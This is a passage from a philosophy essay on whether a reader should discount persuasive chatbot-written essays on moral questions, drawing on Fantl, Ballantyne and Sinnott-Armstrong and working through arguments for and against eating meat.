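If a reader ignores every argument she has reason to think a chatbot could match on the other side, it is hard to see how she could ever change her mind about a moral question. Plato feared that misology, the hatred of argument, would make young men careless about right and wrong, but it might just as easily make them cling to the views they already hold.

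Alexander still trusts his own reasoning about most things, and gives up only on judging notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most people should be more stubborn than he is, because almost anyone could talk them into almost anything. A person who refuses to believe anything that sounds weird is safer from swindlers and terrorists. But Alexander admits that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird, and that only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that a basic belief is wrong.

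One of his readers, a law student who had been researching the history of eugenics, commented that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilization. When the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell*, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student considered Butler wrong about everything else. Perhaps Butler was right because clever arguments did not move him, but the same stubbornness would also have led him to reject clever arguments that were correct.

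Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind and Replies*, accepts the charge of dogmatism and defends it. His argument has three steps:

1. You can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true, even after meeting an argument against it in which you can find no flaw.
2. If you know something, you should do whatever it gives you a decisive reason to do.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason to disregard it.

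If you know that the conclusion of an argument is false, you should disregard the argument. One worry is that people often think they know things when they don't. Fantl replies that people can misapply any true principle. It is safe to serve a dish without peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy, and that is true even though a cook may be wrong about what is in the dish.

This is a fair defence of the principle, but it doesn't help a person who is unsure whether she knows. A cook can check the label, but on a disputed moral question, people also disagree about whether anyone knows the answer, so each side can use Fantl's principle to ignore the other.

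Ballantyne and Fantl also disagree about amateurs. Ballantyne thinks that an amateur who can't answer an argument should ask whether an expert in her position would become less confident, and if so, become less confident herself. Fantl's amateur can reply that the argument looks worrying to her because she doesn't really understand it. This is a good reply to a chatbot's essay about nuclear waste if she has solid grounds for her own view. It is much less useful when the argument is simple and she fully understands it.

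A reader can better answer the charge of dogmatism by discounting arguments on both sides equally, since a dogmatist ignores only those against her own view. If the reader decides that persuasive essays are uninformative, she also has to ignore the ones that persuaded her, and her confidence in some of her opinions will return to 0.5. The same reasoning applies to beliefs she learned at home. If her parents would have taught her that eating meat is fine whether or not it is, their teaching is no more informative than an essay a chatbot would have written either way. A person who discounts this thoroughly is hardly dogmatic, but she may wonder whether she has reason to believe anything about right and wrong.

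### Whether moral skepticism follows

Some philosophers use the same kind of reasoning against moral beliefs in general, arguing that evolution and culture would have given people these beliefs whether or not they were true. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reviews this and other skeptical arguments in *Moral Skepticism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002, revised 2024). Critics reply that moral facts may help explain why people hold moral beliefs, or that a moral belief can be justified even if moral facts don't help explain it.

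Sinnott-Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of skeptic. The dogmatic moral skeptic claims that nobody is ever justified in any substantive moral belief. The Pyrrhonian moral skeptic neither makes this claim nor denies it. The most common argument for the dogmatic version is that intelligent, well-meaning people disagree about abortion, capital punishment and many other issues. Sinnott-Armstrong answers that these people may still agree about other things, such as that it is wrong to torture babies for pleasure. He adds that they might settle some of their disputes if they were better informed and less biased.

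Machine-written essays add little to the argument from disagreement. When a thoughtful person disagrees with you after years of reflection, that is some evidence that careful thought can lead to her conclusion. A chatbot's essay doesn't provide this evidence, since the chatbot wrote it only because somebody asked.

Sinnott-Armstrong's own compromise uses what he calls contrast classes. A father at the zoo sees a striped animal and believes it is a zebra. He has good evidence that it isn't a lion or a horse, but none that it isn't a mule with painted stripes. So he is justified in believing it is a zebra out of the class {lion, horse, zebra}, but not out of a class that includes painted mules. In the same way, a moral belief may be justified against the alternatives most people would take seriously in an ordinary discussion, but not against moral nihilism, the view that nothing is morally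 wrong.

Some philosophers say that only the ordinary alternatives are relevant in a hospital, but that nihilism becomes relevant in a philosophy seminar. Sinnott-Armstrong asks what happens when a student in the seminar says that a doctor on the hospital's ethics committee has no justification for her view. It is hard to say whether the student's alternatives or the doctor's are the ones that count. His Pyrrhonian declines to say, and so takes no position on whether the doctor is justified without qualification.

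Contrast classes help to limit what two opposed essays can show. An essay against eating meat and an essay for it normally both assume that some things are wrong, so a draw between them is no reason to accept or reject moral nihilism. Contrast classes also give readers a reason to ask which alternatives both essays leave out. For example, the father in Sinnott-Armstrong's case might be justified in thinking that he should tell his children the truth rather than lie, without being justified in thinking that he should tell it rather than say nothing.

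### Whether it is wrong to eat meat

Suppose that the reader's two essays come down to the following arguments. The first is against eating meat:

1. It is wrong to make an animal suffer badly, or to kill it, for a pleasure that people could easily do without.
2. Farmers who raise animals for meat kill them, and many of the animals suffer badly first.
3. Most people in rich countries could easily do without meat.
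4. So most people in rich countries who buy meat take part in something wrong.

The second is in favour:

1. People may raise and kill animals for food if they give them a good life and a quick death.
2. Most farm animals would never have lived at all if nobody ate meat.
3. Meat is nourishing, gives many people a living, and is part of meals that bring families together.
4. So people who buy meat do nothing wrong.

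Before choosing a response, she should check whether the conclusions follow. The argument for eating meat starts with the condition that the animal has a good life and a quick death, but its conclusion omits this condition. The *Dissoi Logoi* drops qualifiers in the same way. With the condition restored, the argument supports eating meat only from such animals. The second premise doesn't justify eating other meat, because being born doesn't benefit an animal whose life is miserable. The argument against eating meat groups suffering and killing together, though a person might object to only one of them.

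After this check, the two arguments conflict less than they seemed to. The first is a case against buying meat from animals that suffered badly, and the second contains no defense of buying it. If the reader accepts the first argument's claims about suffering, she should stop buying such meat, and she can look into which farms it comes from. A different defender of meat might deny that animal suffering matters much, and then she would need to hear that argument too. The two arguments still conflict over whether it is wrong to kill an animal that has lived well, because their first premises contain opposite answers to that question.

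If she suspends judgment about this, she stops telling friends on either side that they are wrong, and looks for something that might settle the question, such as whether a cow has any interest in living longer. She still has to decide what to have for dinner, and Sextus would have her follow the customs of her household. But a hunter who can't tell whether the movement in the bushes is a deer or a person has also suspended judgment, and he should not shoot. How far this comparison applies depends on how bad the killing would be if it is wrong, and on how much giving up beef would matter to her.

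If she discounts the essays, she asks what she believed before she read them, and why. If she became a vegetarian last week because of an earlier chatbot essay, she should go back to being unsure. If she has eaten meat all her life without questioning it, she may be tempted to reply, like Moore, that she is more certain that eating meat is all right than she is of any premise in the case against it. McPherson's *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?* examines this reply to Tom Regan and James Rachels, two well-known critics of meat-eating. The reply closely resembles Moore's original argument, but McPherson warns against assuming that all such arguments are equally good.

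The reader's certainty is weaker than Moore's in at least two ways. She enjoys meat, so she would probably feel certain even if she were wrong. And a vegetarian can say with equal conviction that killing a healthy calf for its taste is wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines two friends, Thelma and Louise, who know they disagree about eating meat. He finds it implausible that both could be justified in keeping their beliefs without being able to give any reason for them. So the reader can reasonably ignore how persuasive the essays were, but she still needs some reason of her own for her belief.

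If she weighs the values, she compares what the cow would lose with what people would gain. The cow might have lived another fifteen years in a field. People get a meal they like, a farmer earns a living, and a family keeps up a tradition. She would want to know which of these benefits people could keep without killing the cow. The family could probably eat something else together, while the farmer might have trouble finding other work. She may also be tempted to compromise, for example by eating beef only on special occasions. That may be the right answer, but a position halfway between the two essays is no more likely to be correct than either of them. She would still have to justify eating beef on those occasions if she thinks the cow's remaining years matter a great deal, and she would have no reason to limit herself to them if she thinks those years hardly matter.
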